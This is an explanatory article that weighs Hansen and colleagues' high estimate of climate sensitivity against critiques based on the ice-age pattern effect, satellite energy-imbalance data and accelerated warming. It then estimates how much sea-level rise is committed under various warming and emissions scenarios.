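In *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), Hansen and colleagues put equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) at 4.8°C, with a 95% range of 3.6 to 6.0°C. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Hansen and colleagues also calculated that today's greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by 10°C if their concentrations never fell, or by 8°C if today's aerosols also remained.

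Hansen and colleagues add in their abstract that this equilibrium warming is not "committed" warming, because a rapid phase-out of greenhouse gas emissions would prevent most of it. The abstract of their May 2023 preprint gave the same 10°C and 8°C figures without that sentence, so anyone who read only the preprint could easily have taken 10°C as a forecast.

### Where the 10°C comes from

The calculation starts with a greenhouse gas forcing of 4.6 W/m² relative to 7,000 years ago, when Hansen and colleagues think CO2 was about 260 ppm. They put the forcing relative to 1750 at 4.1 W/m². An ECS of 4.8°C corresponds to 1.2°C of warming per W/m², so 4.6 W/m² gives about 5.5°C.

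The rest comes from slow feedbacks, which ECS leaves out. If the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica melted, the darker surface would absorb another 2 W/m² of sunlight. A warmer world also releases methane and other gases, which Hansen and colleagues represent by adding a quarter to the total:

(4.6 + 2) × 1.25 = 8.25 W/m²

8.25 × 1.2 = 9.9°C

Aerosol cooling of 1.5 W/m² that lasted forever would lower the result to 7.7°C, which they round to 8°C.

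With the IPCC's ECS of 3°C, or 0.75°C per W/m², the same calculation gives 6.2°C, so the higher sensitivity accounts for less than 4°C of the 10°C. Most of the figure comes from assuming that greenhouse gases stay at today's level for as long as it takes Antarctica to melt. Hansen and colleagues do not predict that outcome on "a time scale people care about". They use the number to show how far the climate is from balance with the gases now in the air.

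They also object to the usual alternative, which is to estimate the warming that would follow an immediate end to greenhouse gas emissions. They call this "ill-posed as well as unrealistic" because the result depends on whether aerosol emissions stop too. Like Hare and Meinshausen, they would rather estimate the warming under the fastest plausible phase-out. They accept that CO2 would at first fall by a few ppm a year if emissions ended, but say uptake would soon slow. They therefore consider emission cuts insufficient and call for further measures to change the planet's energy balance.

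### The ice-age calculation

The climate sensitivity estimate of 4.8°C comes mainly from the last ice age, which peaked about 20,000 years ago. Ice-age conditions lasted for thousands of years, so the planet must have been close to energy balance, within about 0.1 W/m² by Hansen and colleagues' estimate. A larger imbalance would have changed temperature or sea level more than the records show. Because this imbalance was near zero, the sensitivity is the temperature change divided by the forcing, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how fast the ocean takes up heat.

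Hansen's group used an ice-age cooling of 7°C, with an uncertainty of 1°C, relative to 7,000 years ago. They chose that later date because the ice sheets had stopped shrinking by then and people had probably had little effect on the climate. The 7°C is larger than older estimates. In the early 1980s, the standard reconstruction relied on the shells of tiny sea creatures and the assumption that each species had always lived at the temperatures it prefers today. Hansen's group suspected that the species had partly adapted to the cold, which would make the reconstructed ocean too warm. Newer reconstructions avoid this problem by using the chemistry of the shells. Separate evidence from gases dissolved in ancient groundwater shows that land at low and middle latitudes cooled by about 5.8°C.

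The forcing has two parts. Bubbles in Antarctic ice record the lower levels of CO2, methane and nitrous oxide, which account for 2.25 W/m². Bright ice sheets, sparser vegetation and land exposed by the lower sea account for roughly another 3.5 W/m². Because ECS excludes slow changes of this kind, the calculation has to treat them as forcing:

7 / (2.25 + 3.5) = 1.22°C per W/m²

Rounding this to 1.2°C per W/m² and multiplying by 4 W/m² for a doubling of CO2 gives 4.8°C. The newer forcing figure of about 4 W/m² replaces the 3.7 W/m² of the older formula. Hansen and colleagues repeated the calculation for the previous ice age and the warm period after it, dividing 7.5°C by 5.5 W/m² to get 1.36°C per W/m². This adds only modest support, because they had no comparable temperature reconstruction for the earlier ice age and based its surface forcing on the estimate for the later one.

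"Global warming in the pipeline" reports that its result excludes an ECS as low as 3°C with 99.7% confidence. That confidence depends heavily on its estimate of 3.5 ± 1 W/m² for the forcing from glacial surface changes, which the paper acknowledges is partly a matter of judgement. Its separate estimates of 3.2 W/m² for ice sheets, 0.9 for vegetation and 0.67 for exposed land add up to about 4.8 W/m², which would reduce the ECS to 4.0°C. However, the paper considers the vegetation figure exaggerated and notes that clouds may hide much of the ice from the sun, which would reduce the ice-sheet forcing.

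Lewis objected that the calculation combines a large cooling with a small forcing. Both choices raise the answer.

### How ice sheets changed the clouds

Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*. They accepted the cold ice age but questioned whether it is a fair guide to warming from CO2, because of the pattern effect. Ice sheets covered much of North America, altered the winds and strongly cooled the North Pacific and North Atlantic, where colder water favours low clouds. These clouds reflected sunlight and cooled the planet further. Doubling CO2 today would not produce the same pattern in reverse.

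To measure the effect, Cooper and colleagues ran five atmospheric models with sea surface conditions from before industrialisation, from the ice age and from long simulations of doubled CO2. They kept greenhouse gases and ice sheets the same in every run, so that any change in the energy flowing to space came from the sea surface. They also tested four reconstructions of the ice-age ocean. Their central estimate is that the planet sheds 0.37 W/m² more per degree of warming from CO2 than the ice-age evidence suggests, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

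They also used a larger forcing, from a 2020 assessment for the World Climate Research Programme. It has 6.15 W/m² from everything except CO2, including 1.0 W/m² from the extra dust in the ice-age air. Adding about 1.7 W/m² for CO2 brings the total to 7.9 W/m². The effect of each choice is easy to calculate. Divide the forcing by the cooling to get λ for the ice age, add 0.37 for the pattern effect, and divide 4 W/m² by the result:

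| Cooling and forcing | ECS without pattern correction | ECS with pattern correction |
|---|---|---|
| 7°C and 5.75 W/m² (Hansen and colleagues) | 4.9°C | 3.4°C |
| 7°C and 7.9 W/m² | 3.5°C | 2.7°C |
| 6°C and 7.9 W/m² (Cooper and colleagues) | 3.0°C | 2.4°C |

The last value matches Cooper and colleagues' published median of 2.4°C from ice-age evidence alone. Either the larger forcing or the pattern correction alone lowers Hansen and colleagues' estimate to about 3.5°C. Whether the ice age was 6 or 7°C colder affects the estimate much less, although the temperature reconstructions have received much of the attention.

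The larger forcing lies almost four standard deviations from Hansen and colleagues' central value, so their 99.7% confidence is justified only if a published estimate is nearly impossible. Part of the gap arises because Hansen and colleagues leave out dust. They regard natural aerosols as a fast feedback that belongs inside ECS, as clouds do. Without dust, the forcing is 6.9 W/m², still just outside their 95% range. A 7°C cooling then gives an ECS of 4.1°C, or 3.0°C with the pattern correction. Cooper and colleagues agree that how to treat dust and vegetation needs more research. Warming from CO2 is unlikely to remove as much dust as the end of an ice age did, which is a good reason not to count all of the dust change as feedback.

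The two groups also disagree about how strongly each watt of ice-sheet forcing affects the climate. Hansen and colleagues cite models in which a watt of ice-sheet forcing cools the planet half to three-quarters as much as a watt from CO2. Cooper and colleagues find that ice-age forcing as a whole has about 1.7 times the effect of CO2 per watt. They attribute some of the older, lower values to earlier definitions of forcing, and others to simplified clouds or unrealistic sea temperatures.

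One weakness of the pattern correction is that it depends on how well atmospheric models simulate clouds. Another is that ice-age evidence alone still leaves a 5–95% range of 1.4 to 5.0°C, which includes 4.8°C. Cooper and colleagues exclude that value only by adding evidence from recent warming, individual feedbacks and the Pliocene, a warm period about 3 million years ago. Their combined estimate is 2.9°C, with a range of 2.1 to 4.1°C. The top of the range rises to 4.7°C under a different starting assumption about which sensitivities are plausible.

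Hansen and colleagues distrust such combinations. They argue that complex statistics can hide biased assumptions, that small errors in feedbacks cause large errors in ECS, and that nobody has measured the aerosol forcing well enough to infer the sensitivity from recent warming. These criticisms of the other lines of evidence are fair, but they do not reduce the uncertainty in the ice-age forcing.

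### Warmer climates of the past

The last 66 million years include periods much warmer than today. Hansen and colleagues reconstructed temperatures over this time from oxygen isotopes in the shells of creatures that lived on the deep-sea floor. They divided each temperature change by their sensitivity to find the forcing, then used the forcing to calculate how much CO2 the air must have contained. An ECS of 4.8°C gives about 1,200 ppm in the hottest period, around 50 million years ago, 450 ppm when large ice sheets formed on Antarctica 34 million years ago, and 325 ppm in the Pliocene.

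Hansen and colleagues present this calculation as support for high sensitivity, but the sensitivity is one of its inputs. The only independent test is whether the resulting CO2 levels match those that other researchers infer from fossils and sediments. For the start of Antarctic glaciation, one recent review gives about 700 to 1,100 ppm, roughly twice the level the calculation requires. An ECS of 4°C, the lowest they think plausible, would require about 500 ppm, slightly closer to the review's range. They reply that the fossil estimates disagree widely and that the higher ones cannot be right if CO2 controls the temperature. If they are right, the record does little to support an ECS of 4.8°C over a lower value.

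CO2 in the Pliocene was near 400 ppm, not far from today's level, and recent reconstructions put the warming at about 4°C instead of 3°C. Taken at face value, this implies an ECS of 4.8°C, the same figure that Hansen and colleagues got from the ice age.

Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, also applied their method to the Pliocene. Smaller ice sheets and different vegetation and land heights had warmed the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean especially strongly, which reduced low cloud and amplified the warming. All five atmospheric models were more sensitive to Pliocene conditions than to a doubling of CO2 today. Combining this result with the ice-age and other evidence gives an ECS of 2.8°C, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0°C.

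Cooper and colleagues' correction is weakest in the Southern Ocean, where few Pliocene records exist. In long simulations where only CO2 is increased, this ocean keeps warming for thousands of years, so some of the warming they attribute to ice sheets and land could be a very slow response to CO2. If so, their correction is too large for the eventual warming, though it may still be right for this century.

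### Aerosols and the missing warming

If ECS is 4.8°C, the planet should have warmed more than it has. Hansen and colleagues calculated that greenhouse gases alone would have caused 1.5°C more warming by 2022 than observed, and concluded that aerosol cooling accounted for most or all of the difference. They estimated that this cooling peaked around 2010 at 1.5 to 2 W/m² or more.

"Global warming in the pipeline" (Hansen et al., 2023) tries to support its case for high climate sensitivity with older evidence. Greenhouse gas forcing grew by about 0.5 W/m² over the 6,000 years before industrialisation, yet the temperature hardly changed. The paper suggests that smoke from wood fires and particles from farming and land clearance cancelled the warming. This is possible, but the paper did not model how changes in Earth's orbit affected each region over the same period, and it says others should.

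The energy balance gives a rough idea of what high sensitivity requires today. With an ECS of 4.8°C, λ is 4 / 4.8, or 0.83 W/m² per °C. The warming so far is 1.37°C and the measured imbalance is 1.12 W/m², so the total forcing must be:

1.12 + 0.83 × 1.37 = 2.26 W/m²

IGCC's central estimate of the forcing is 3.10 W/m². In the high-sensitivity case, aerosols would have to cool by 1.8 W/m², which is about 0.84 W/m² more than IGCC's central estimate for aerosol cooling and outside its range of 0.40 to 1.58 W/m². With an ECS of 3°C, the required forcing is 2.95 W/m², close to IGCC's forcing estimate.

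A high sensitivity could also be consistent with ordinary aerosol cooling, but only if the pattern effect is near the upper end of researchers' estimates. This effect is the extra heat the planet sheds because of recent sea-surface temperature patterns. Zhou and colleagues estimated it at 0.63 W/m². At that value, the required forcing would rise to 2.89 W/m², and aerosol cooling would need to be only about 1.2 W/m², well inside the range.

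The temperature record cannot show whether climate sensitivity is high. Hansen and colleagues showed that a NASA model with an ECS of about 2.6°C reproduces recent warming with the IPCC's aerosol forcing. A calculation with an ECS of 4°C does so equally well with stronger aerosol forcing. The two available measurements, the warming and the energy imbalance, are not enough to determine three unknowns (sensitivity, forcing and how fast the ocean mixes heat downward).

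### The growing energy imbalance

Earth's energy imbalance has grown quickly. The IPCC's 2021 report gave an average of 0.79 W/m², and *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026) gives 1.12 W/m². Each average covers more than a decade, so comparing them understates the recent change. Satellite measurements show the imbalance growing by about 0.44 W/m² per decade between 2003 and 2024, more than doubling over that period.

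Most climate models do not reproduce such fast growth in Earth's energy imbalance. Live Science's *Earth's energy imbalance is much more extreme than climate models show* reports on a study led by Seiji Yukimoto of Japan's Meteorological Research Institute, who suspects that the models misrepresent how clouds respond to changes in aerosols. Falling pollution, cloud feedbacks and natural variability could all contribute to the growth. Hansen and colleagues found that the planet absorbed 1.05 W/m² more sunlight in 2015–2022 than in the first ten years of satellite data. Absorption rose by 0.77 W/m² in the southern mid-latitudes, where few ships sail, so cleaner ship fuel is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

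In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025) found no clear link between a fast-growing energy imbalance and high climate sensitivity in 37 climate models. A more sensitive climate absorbs more sunlight as it warms, but it also warms faster and sends more infrared to space, so the two effects partly cancel in the total imbalance.

They therefore looked at sunlight and infrared separately. From 2001 to 2023, satellites measured strong rises in both absorbed sunlight and outgoing infrared. Models with a low ECS showed only weak changes in both. Every model with an ECS of 2.93°C or below fell outside the observed range. One model with an ECS of 2.6°C produced a large enough rise in absorbed sunlight in just one of its 50 runs. Giving atmospheric models the observed sea temperatures brought them closer to the satellite data, but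 the least sensitive ones still fell well short. The pattern effect therefore probably does not explain the mismatch.

This is good evidence against an ECS of 2 or 2.5°C. It is much weaker evidence for or against 4.8°C, because the models with an ECS of 4°C or more differ widely from one another, and some match the satellite data no better than models near 3°C do. Absorbed sunlight has also increased more per degree of warming than in any of the 37 models. If every model is missing the same process, the high-sensitivity models may come closest to the data for the wrong reason.

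Aerosols are the most obvious explanation for the mismatch between low-sensitivity models and the satellite data. For a model with an ECS of 2.5°C to match the data, the recent loss of aerosol cooling would have to be at least 50% larger than the models assume, which Myhre and colleagues consider unlikely. Even a loss that large might not support the case for low sensitivity. It would be easiest to explain if aerosol cooling had been strong to begin with, and strong aerosol cooling implies a more sensitive climate.

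Together with the work on past climates, these results favour an ECS of roughly 3 to 4°C, which puts the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C near the low end. The remaining disagreement is narrower than the one between 3 and 4.8°C. Cooper and colleagues' central estimates of 2.8 and 2.9°C are slightly below Myhre and colleagues' cut-off, but their ranges extend above it.

### Faster warming

Hansen and colleagues also predicted in 2023 that warming would speed up from 0.18°C per decade in 1970–2010 to at least 0.27°C per decade after 2010. The climate scientist Michael Mann replied that they had not shown that warming was accelerating or that Earth's energy imbalance was growing. He also pointed out that surface warming should roughly stop when CO2 emissions do. This does not contradict Hansen and colleagues, who had said that their equilibrium warming was not committed. Later measurements have supported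 them over Mann on both the acceleration and the growing imbalance.

The next two years were exceptionally hot. *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, a 2025 follow-up paper by Hansen and others, reports that global temperature jumped by more than 0.4°C and reached a 12-month peak of 1.6°C above the 1880–1920 average in August 2024. It attributes about half of the jump to a weak El Niño and most of the rest to cleaner ship fuel.

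This explanation requires the ship fuel rules to have contributed more than 0.1°C of warming. In the two-box model with average settings, a forcing of 1 W/m² warms the surface by about 0.38°C in five years. The 0.5 W/m² that Hansen's team attributes to the rules would give 0.19°C, while the 0.12 W/m² typical of other studies would give less than 0.05°C. The explanation works only if nearly every other group has underestimated the forcing from the rules by a factor of about four.

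Whatever caused the hot years, they do not by themselves prove a lasting change in the trend. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) tested five temperature datasets for such a change after estimating and removing the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the sun. They found an acceleration with more than 98% confidence in all five. Without this adjustment, confidence does not reach 95%. When they left out 2023 and 2024, confidence in the adjusted data still reached 95% in two of the five datasets.

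The current rate of warming is less certain than the fact that warming has accelerated. If the trend changed abruptly, it did so in 2013 or 2014, and warming since then has been 0.34 to 0.42°C per decade. A smoothly accelerating curve gives a current rate of 0.25 to 0.29°C per decade. Foster and Rahmstorf prefer the higher rates because those rates agree better with straight lines fitted to successive ten-year periods. But their method may not have removed all of the El Niño warming in 2023 and 2024, and two unusually warm years at the end of a short period can raise its trend considerably. In Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*, Foster acknowledged that scientists have "many opinions" about the current rate.

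Foster and Rahmstorf did not analyse what caused the acceleration, and the observed temperatures lie within the range that climate models predicted. The acceleration also does little to distinguish high from moderate sensitivity. Foster and Rahmstorf cite an earlier estimate that human forcing grew by 0.4 W/m² per decade in 2000–2009 and by 0.6 W/m² per decade in 2010–2019. That 50% increase would by itself raise the warming rate from 0.18 to about 0.27°C per decade, whatever the ECS. Hansen and colleagues used similar reasoning to predict faster warming, with forcing growing by 0.3 W/m² per decade before 2010 and by 0.5 to 0.6 W/m² per decade afterwards. Their correct prediction is evidence that aerosol cooling declined, but only indirect evidence that the climate is very sensitive.

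### What high sensitivity would change

The dispute matters a great deal for future warming but less for what happens once CO2 emissions stop. The first three rows of the table come from the two-box model, in which CO2 doubles over 70 years and then stays constant. The last row is interpolated between the ZECMIP runs in which two groups varied ECS from 2 to 5°C within a single model.

| | ECS of 3°C | ECS of 4.8°C | Difference |
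|---|---|---|---|
| Warming while CO2 doubles | 1.9°C | 2.5°C | 0.6°C |
| Eventual further warming if CO2 stays constant | 1.1°C | 2.3°C | 1.2°C |
| Part of that in the first 50 years | 0.3°C | 0.5°C | 0.2°C |
| Change 50 years after CO2 emissions stop | −0.03 to 0.07°C | 0.17 to 0.20°C | 0.1 to 0.2°C |

High sensitivity more than doubles the eventual warming at constant CO2 and raises the warming that people cause while they are still emitting by about 30%. If warming per tonne rose by the same proportion, 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 would cause 0.59°C of warming instead of 0.45°C. The remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C would shrink by a much larger proportion, because people have already used most of the allowance. That allowance, counted from the middle of 2016–2025, would be about 270 billion tonnes of CO2 instead of 360 billion, and people had emitted 213 billion tonnes by the end of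 2025. Subtracting those emissions and 7 billion tonnes for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost would leave about 50 billion tonnes, a little over one year of emissions, instead of 130 billion.

Higher climate sensitivity raises the zero emissions commitment by only 0.1 to 0.2°C. The main reason is that the ocean responds slowly, since higher sensitivity would add about as little further warming over 50 years even if CO2 concentrations stayed constant instead of falling. Higher sensitivity is therefore mostly a reason to cut emissions sooner, because it makes each further tonne more harmful but adds little warming in the decades after emissions stop.

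Over longer periods this reasoning could fail if sensitivity is high, because the ocean keeps warming for centuries while CO2 uptake slows. By the simple formula for the long run, if emissions stopped at 800 ppm, warming would eventually fall by about 12% with an ECS of 3°C but rise by about 8% with an ECS of 4.8°C.

The table also assumes that feedbacks stay constant and that carbon sinks weaken no more in a more sensitive climate. If the ECS is high because clouds will amplify warming more strongly as the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean catch up with warming elsewhere, some of that warming could appear after emissions stop. Soils and forests could also lose more carbon in a hotter world. Models in which both happen would have a higher zero emissions commitment than the two models in the last row, which are of an older and simpler type.

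Losing aerosols could warm the surface much faster, but the CO2-only measure excludes this warming. If the ECS is 4.8°C and aerosols now cool the planet by 1.8 W/m², losing them all would warm the surface by about 1.1°C within ten years. With an ECS of 3°C and 0.96 W/m² of aerosol cooling, the warming would be about 0.5°C. Falling methane would offset part of the warming in either case. But if Hansen and colleagues are right about both sensitivity and aerosols, the order in which people cut sulphur, methane and CO2 would matter far more than one would expect from the near-zero commitment for CO2.

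## Sea-level rise after temperatures stabilise

The surface may nearly stop warming when CO2 emissions stop, but the sea would keep rising for centuries. Sea level depends on how much heat the ocean has gained and how much land ice has melted. Both amounts keep increasing while the surface stays warm, so sea-level rise depends on how long the warmth lasts as well as how warm it gets.

Sea-level commitment is the future rise that follows from past emissions, or from a given level of warming if it persists. The commitment from persistent warming is far larger, because past emissions alone may not keep temperatures at that level.

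*Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (Stokes, Bamber and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on ice and sea level. Sea level rose by about 20 cm between 1901 and 2018. The rate was about 1.4 mm a year for most of the twentieth century, 3.7 mm a year over 2006–2018 and 4.5 mm a year in 2023. According to the Antarctic Environments Portal, expansion of the warming ocean caused 46% of the rise between 1993 and 2018, mountain glaciers 20%, Greenland 15% and Antarctica 8%. Changes in water stored on land caused the rest.

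The same amount of heat raises sea level roughly a hundred times as much when it melts land ice as when it warms seawater. Melting ice can therefore contribute more to sea-level rise than thermal expansion, even though ice absorbs only about 3% of the planet's surplus heat.

### The expanding ocean

Levermann, Clark and colleagues (2013), in *The multimillennial sea-level commitment of global warming*, calculate that warming the whole ocean evenly by 1°C would raise the sea by 0.38 m. Today's energy imbalance of 1.12 W/m² is enough to warm the ocean by an average of about 0.003°C a year:

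0.003 × 380 mm = 1.1 mm a year

The actual sea-level rise from thermal expansion over 2006–2018 was about 1.4 mm a year. It was faster because much of the heat was still in the upper ocean, where the water is warmer and so expands more for the same amount of heat.

In the full ZECMIP models, ocean heat uptake falls by only about half in the roughly 80 years after CO2 emissions stop, so the ocean keeps expanding at about half its earlier rate. The ocean takes about 2,000 years to come close to equilibrium.

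Sea level kept rising after surface warming slowed in two full climate models that a team at Wigley's institution ran in 2005. In one experiment, greenhouse gases rose along a middle path until 2100 and then stayed constant. By 2100, expansion of seawater had raised the sea by 18 cm in one model and 25 cm in the other; neither model included melting ice. Over the next century the surface warmed by only about 0.3°C, but the sea rose another 17 and 21 cm, respectively. In the century after that, the surface warmed by less than 0.1°C and the sea rose a further 14 and 21 cm.

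### Mountain glaciers

A glacier gains snow at the top and loses ice lower down. When the air warms, the lower end melts back until the remaining ice is high and cold enough for snowfall to match melting. This takes decades for small glaciers and centuries for large ones, so most glaciers are still too big for today's climate.

In *Glacier preservation doubled by limiting warming to 1.5°C versus 2.7°C* (2025), Zekollari, Schuster and colleagues ran eight glacier models at constant temperatures until the glaciers had adjusted. Even at present-day temperatures, glaciers eventually lose 39% of their 2020 mass (range 15 to 55%), which raises sea level by 113 mm (43 to 204 mm). ICCI's *New Projections Show Extreme Glacier Loss Already at 2°C* (2025), a summary by a network of ice researchers and policy experts, reports that 54% of the mass would survive at 1.5°C and 24% at 2.7°C. Scaling the 113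 mm in proportion to the mass lost gives an eventual rise of about 130 mm at 1.5°C and 220 mm at 2.7°C. Most of the loss at 1.5°C would therefore happen even without further warming.

Large glaciers near the poles dominate the global figures. At 2°C, the Alps, Iceland and the Rockies of the western United States and Canada would keep only 10 to 15% of their ice. This loss matters more for local water supplies than for sea level, since all the world's mountain glaciers contain only enough ice to raise sea level by about 32 cm.

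### Greenland

Greenland holds enough ice to raise sea level by 7.4 m. It loses ice through surface melting and through glaciers that break up into the sea. Melting exposes darker ice, which absorbs more sunlight. It also lowers the surface into warmer air, which makes the ice melt faster. The air warms by very roughly 0.6°C for every 100 m the surface drops. Above some temperature, this feedback between height and melting can continue until little of the ice sheet remains.

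In the simulations that Levermann and colleagues used, the threshold for near-total loss of the Greenland ice sheet lies between 0.8 and 2.2°C of global warming. Stokes and colleagues report that the best estimate has fallen from 3.1°C to 1.6°C and then to 1.5°C. Human-caused warming was 1.37°C in 2025, which is within the simulated range, so the world may already have crossed the threshold.

Briefly crossing the warming threshold for losing the Greenland ice sheet would not make its complete loss inevitable, because the ice sheet shrinks so slowly near the threshold. Levermann and colleagues estimate that a lasting 2°C of warming would eventually melt enough of Greenland to raise sea level by 6.5 m, but only 0.4 m of that rise would occur within 2,000 years. Quickly bringing warming back below 1.5°C could still prevent complete loss.

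The 0.4 m estimate is probably too low. From 2016 to 2020, the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets together lost about 372 billion tonnes of ice a year, enough to raise sea level by about 1 mm a year, and most of that ice came from Greenland. If Greenland kept adding just 0.5 mm a year for 2,000 years, it would raise sea level by 1 m.

### Antarctica

Antarctica is so cold that little of its surface melts. It loses ice mainly where glaciers flow into the sea and form floating shelves. Floating ice hardly changes sea level when it melts, but the shelves hold back the glaciers behind them. When warm ocean water thins a shelf, the glacier behind it speeds up.

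Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise sea level by 5.3 m, rests on ground below sea level that slopes downward inland. The grounding line is where the ice lifts off the ground and begins to float. If it retreats down such a slope, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster. The faster flow causes more retreat, which can continue until the ground rises again or something else holds the ice back. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. Some think it has already begun around the Amundsen Sea, where most of West Antarctica's ice loss occurs.

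A faster mechanism, marine ice cliff instability, is more doubtful. If the ice shelves vanished, they might leave cliffs too tall to support their own weight, and these cliffs would collapse one after another. Nobody has seen this process in Antarctica, and one recent study found that it might not occur this century. But including it helps some models reproduce the high sea levels of past warm periods.

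Other processes slow the ice loss. Warmer air can bring more snow. The ground also rises as the ice on it loses mass, which can halt a retreating grounding line. This uplift could slow West Antarctic ice loss by up to 40% over several centuries under low emissions, but under high emissions the ice retreats too fast for it to help much.

Klose, Coulon and colleagues (2024), in *The long-term sea-level commitment from Antarctica*, estimated how much ice Antarctica would keep losing after the climate stops changing. They ran two ice-sheet models under low and very high emissions, held the climate constant from points at 50-year intervals between 2050 and 2300, and let the ice respond until the year 7000. Warming under low emissions eventually caused up to 6 m of sea-level rise. West Antarctica collapsed in every run where warming exceeded the level reached by 2100 under very high emissions,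 and Antarctica as a whole contributed up to 40 m.

Very little of this would be visible early on. Stokes and colleagues review simulations of a similar low-emission path, in which Antarctica's contribution to sea level by 2300 ranged from −36 to +46 cm. A small contribution by then would therefore be weak evidence that the ice sheet was safe.

### Sea level per degree

In 2005, Wigley calculated how much sea level would rise if the atmosphere's composition stayed as it was in 2000. His central estimate was 10 cm per century, with a range from near zero to 30 cm, and the rise continued almost steadily until at least 2400. About 40% of the central estimate came from effects he treated as independent of recent forcing, such as the ice sheets' slow response to much older climate changes. With emissions held constant instead, his central estimate was 25 cm per century, with a range from 7 to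 more than 50 cm.

The sea is now rising at 45 cm per century. This does not directly contradict the constant-composition estimate, because greenhouse gas concentrations have kept rising. But Wigley left out faster melting in Greenland and a collapse of West Antarctica, so the upper ends of his ranges were not true upper limits.

Levermann and colleagues looked much further ahead. They combined models of the ocean, glaciers and both ice sheets, and estimated the rise after 2,000 years at a constant temperature as about 2.3 m for each degree of warming above pre-industrial levels:

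1.5 × 2.3 = 3.5 m

2.0 × 2.3 = 4.6 m

Adding up the components gives an estimated sea-level rise of 4.8 m for 2°C of warming, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5 m. Antarctica contributes 3.3 m of this, ocean expansion 0.8 m, Greenland 0.4 m and glaciers 0.3 m. The Antarctic figure is the least direct because it comes from comparing temperature with ice volume in a simulation of the past 5 million years. About two-thirds of the total therefore depends on one model and on the assumption that the ice will respond to rapid warming much as it did to slower changes.

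The glacier figure also looks too high. Levermann and colleagues estimated that glaciers held enough ice to raise sea level by about 0.6 m, nearly twice the newer estimate. Correcting this would lower the total by only 10 or 20 cm, and the Greenland figure is probably too low by more than that.

These totals do not tell us how fast the sea would rise. A simple equation gives a rough idea:

rate of rise = (2.3 × T − S) / τ

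T is the warming in °C, S is how far the sea has already risen in metres, and τ is a response time in years. The expression in brackets is the rise still to come at that temperature. With T at 1.37°C, S at about 0.25 m and a current rate of 4.5 mm a year, τ has to be about 650 years. If the temperature went straight to 1.5 or 2°C and stayed there, the equation would give:

| | 1.5°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
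| Rate at first | 4.9 mm a year | 6.7 mm a year |
| Further rise by 2100 | 0.35 m | 0.47 m |
| Further rise by 2300 | 1.1 m | 1.5 m |
| Rate in 2300 | 3.2 mm a year | 4.4 mm a year |

The extra half a degree adds only 12 cm by 2100 but eventually more than a metre. Real ice sheets have thresholds that this equation leaves out, and a single response time cannot describe both a small glacier and Antarctica. The equation may also underestimate the rate of rise. Stokes and colleagues cite an estimate that the sea will rise by 5.3 mm a year for each degree of warming over the coming decades to a century, or 8 mm a year at 1.5°C. But that estimate would give 7.3 mm a year for today's warming, well above the 4.5 mm measured in 2023.

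### What past emissions have fixed

None of the figures per degree show what past emissions alone would cause, because they assume that the temperature stays up. Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, calculated this separately. They took five standard emissions scenarios and, at the start of each decade from 2020 to 2100, cut all greenhouse gas emissions to zero. They phased out aerosols and other short-lived pollutants gradually over 45 years to avoid a sudden jump in temperature. They then used MAGICC, the simple climate model that Wigley had used, with an added sea-level model to calculate the rise by 2300. These are the median results, relative to the average for 1995–2014:

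| Greenhouse gas emissions stop in | After strong cuts | After roughly current policies | After very high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.29 m | 0.29 m | 0.29 m |
| 2030 | 0.36 m | 0.37 m | 0.39 m |
| 2050 | 0.42 m | 0.58 m | 0.76 m |
| 2070 | 0.44 m | 0.84 m | 1.62 m |
| 2090 | 0.44 m | 1.08 m | 3.02 m |

Emissions up to 2020 commit the world to 0.29 m of sea-level rise by 2300, with a likely range of 0.20 to 0.41 m. Under roughly current policies, emissions between 2020 and 2050 would add as much again, or about 1 cm for each year of emissions. By 2090, the total committed rise would reach 1.08 m, of which strong emissions cuts could have avoided 0.64 m.

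Based on the rates measured since the mid-2000s, about 8 or 9 cm of the rise has already happened. Human emissions to date, including those since 2020, would raise the sea by perhaps another quarter of a metre by 2300, and it could keep rising after that.

The 0.29 m figure could be too low. In low-emission scenarios, the sea-level model gives results near the bottom of the IPCC's range, and a second model that Nauels and colleagues tried was less responsive to emission cuts. The simple model also cannot fully represent how individual West Antarctic glaciers respond to nearby warm water. The differences between the rows of the table are more reliable than the totals, because errors in the starting point largely cancel.

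The rise will also vary from place to place. An ice sheet's gravity pulls the surrounding sea towards it, so when the sheet shrinks, sea level falls nearby and rises by more than the average far away. Pacific islands face a rise about 10% above the global average, partly because they are far from Antarctica. In Oslo, the land is still rising after the loss of the ice-age glaciers that pressed it down, so the sea would fall relative to the land if emissions stopped in time.

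### The cost of delay

Mengel, Nauels and colleagues (2018), in *Committed sea-level rise under the Paris Agreement*, studied how sea level responds if the world reaches net zero but starts cutting emissions late. In their scenarios, CO2 emissions peak in 2020, 2025, 2030 or 2035 and then fall at one of three speeds. Some stop at net zero CO2, which keeps the temperature roughly steady, while others continue to net zero for all greenhouse gases, which lowers it. All have at least a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

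| | Net zero CO2 | Net zero greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Median rise from 2000 to 2300 | 1.16–1.64 m | 0.73–1.23 m |
| Median rate in the 2290s | 3.3–4.9 mm a year | 0.6–2.0 mm a year |

If temperatures stabilise, sea level could still be rising in the 2290s about as fast as it is today. Going further, to net zero emissions of all greenhouse gases, makes the rise by 2300 about 40 cm smaller.

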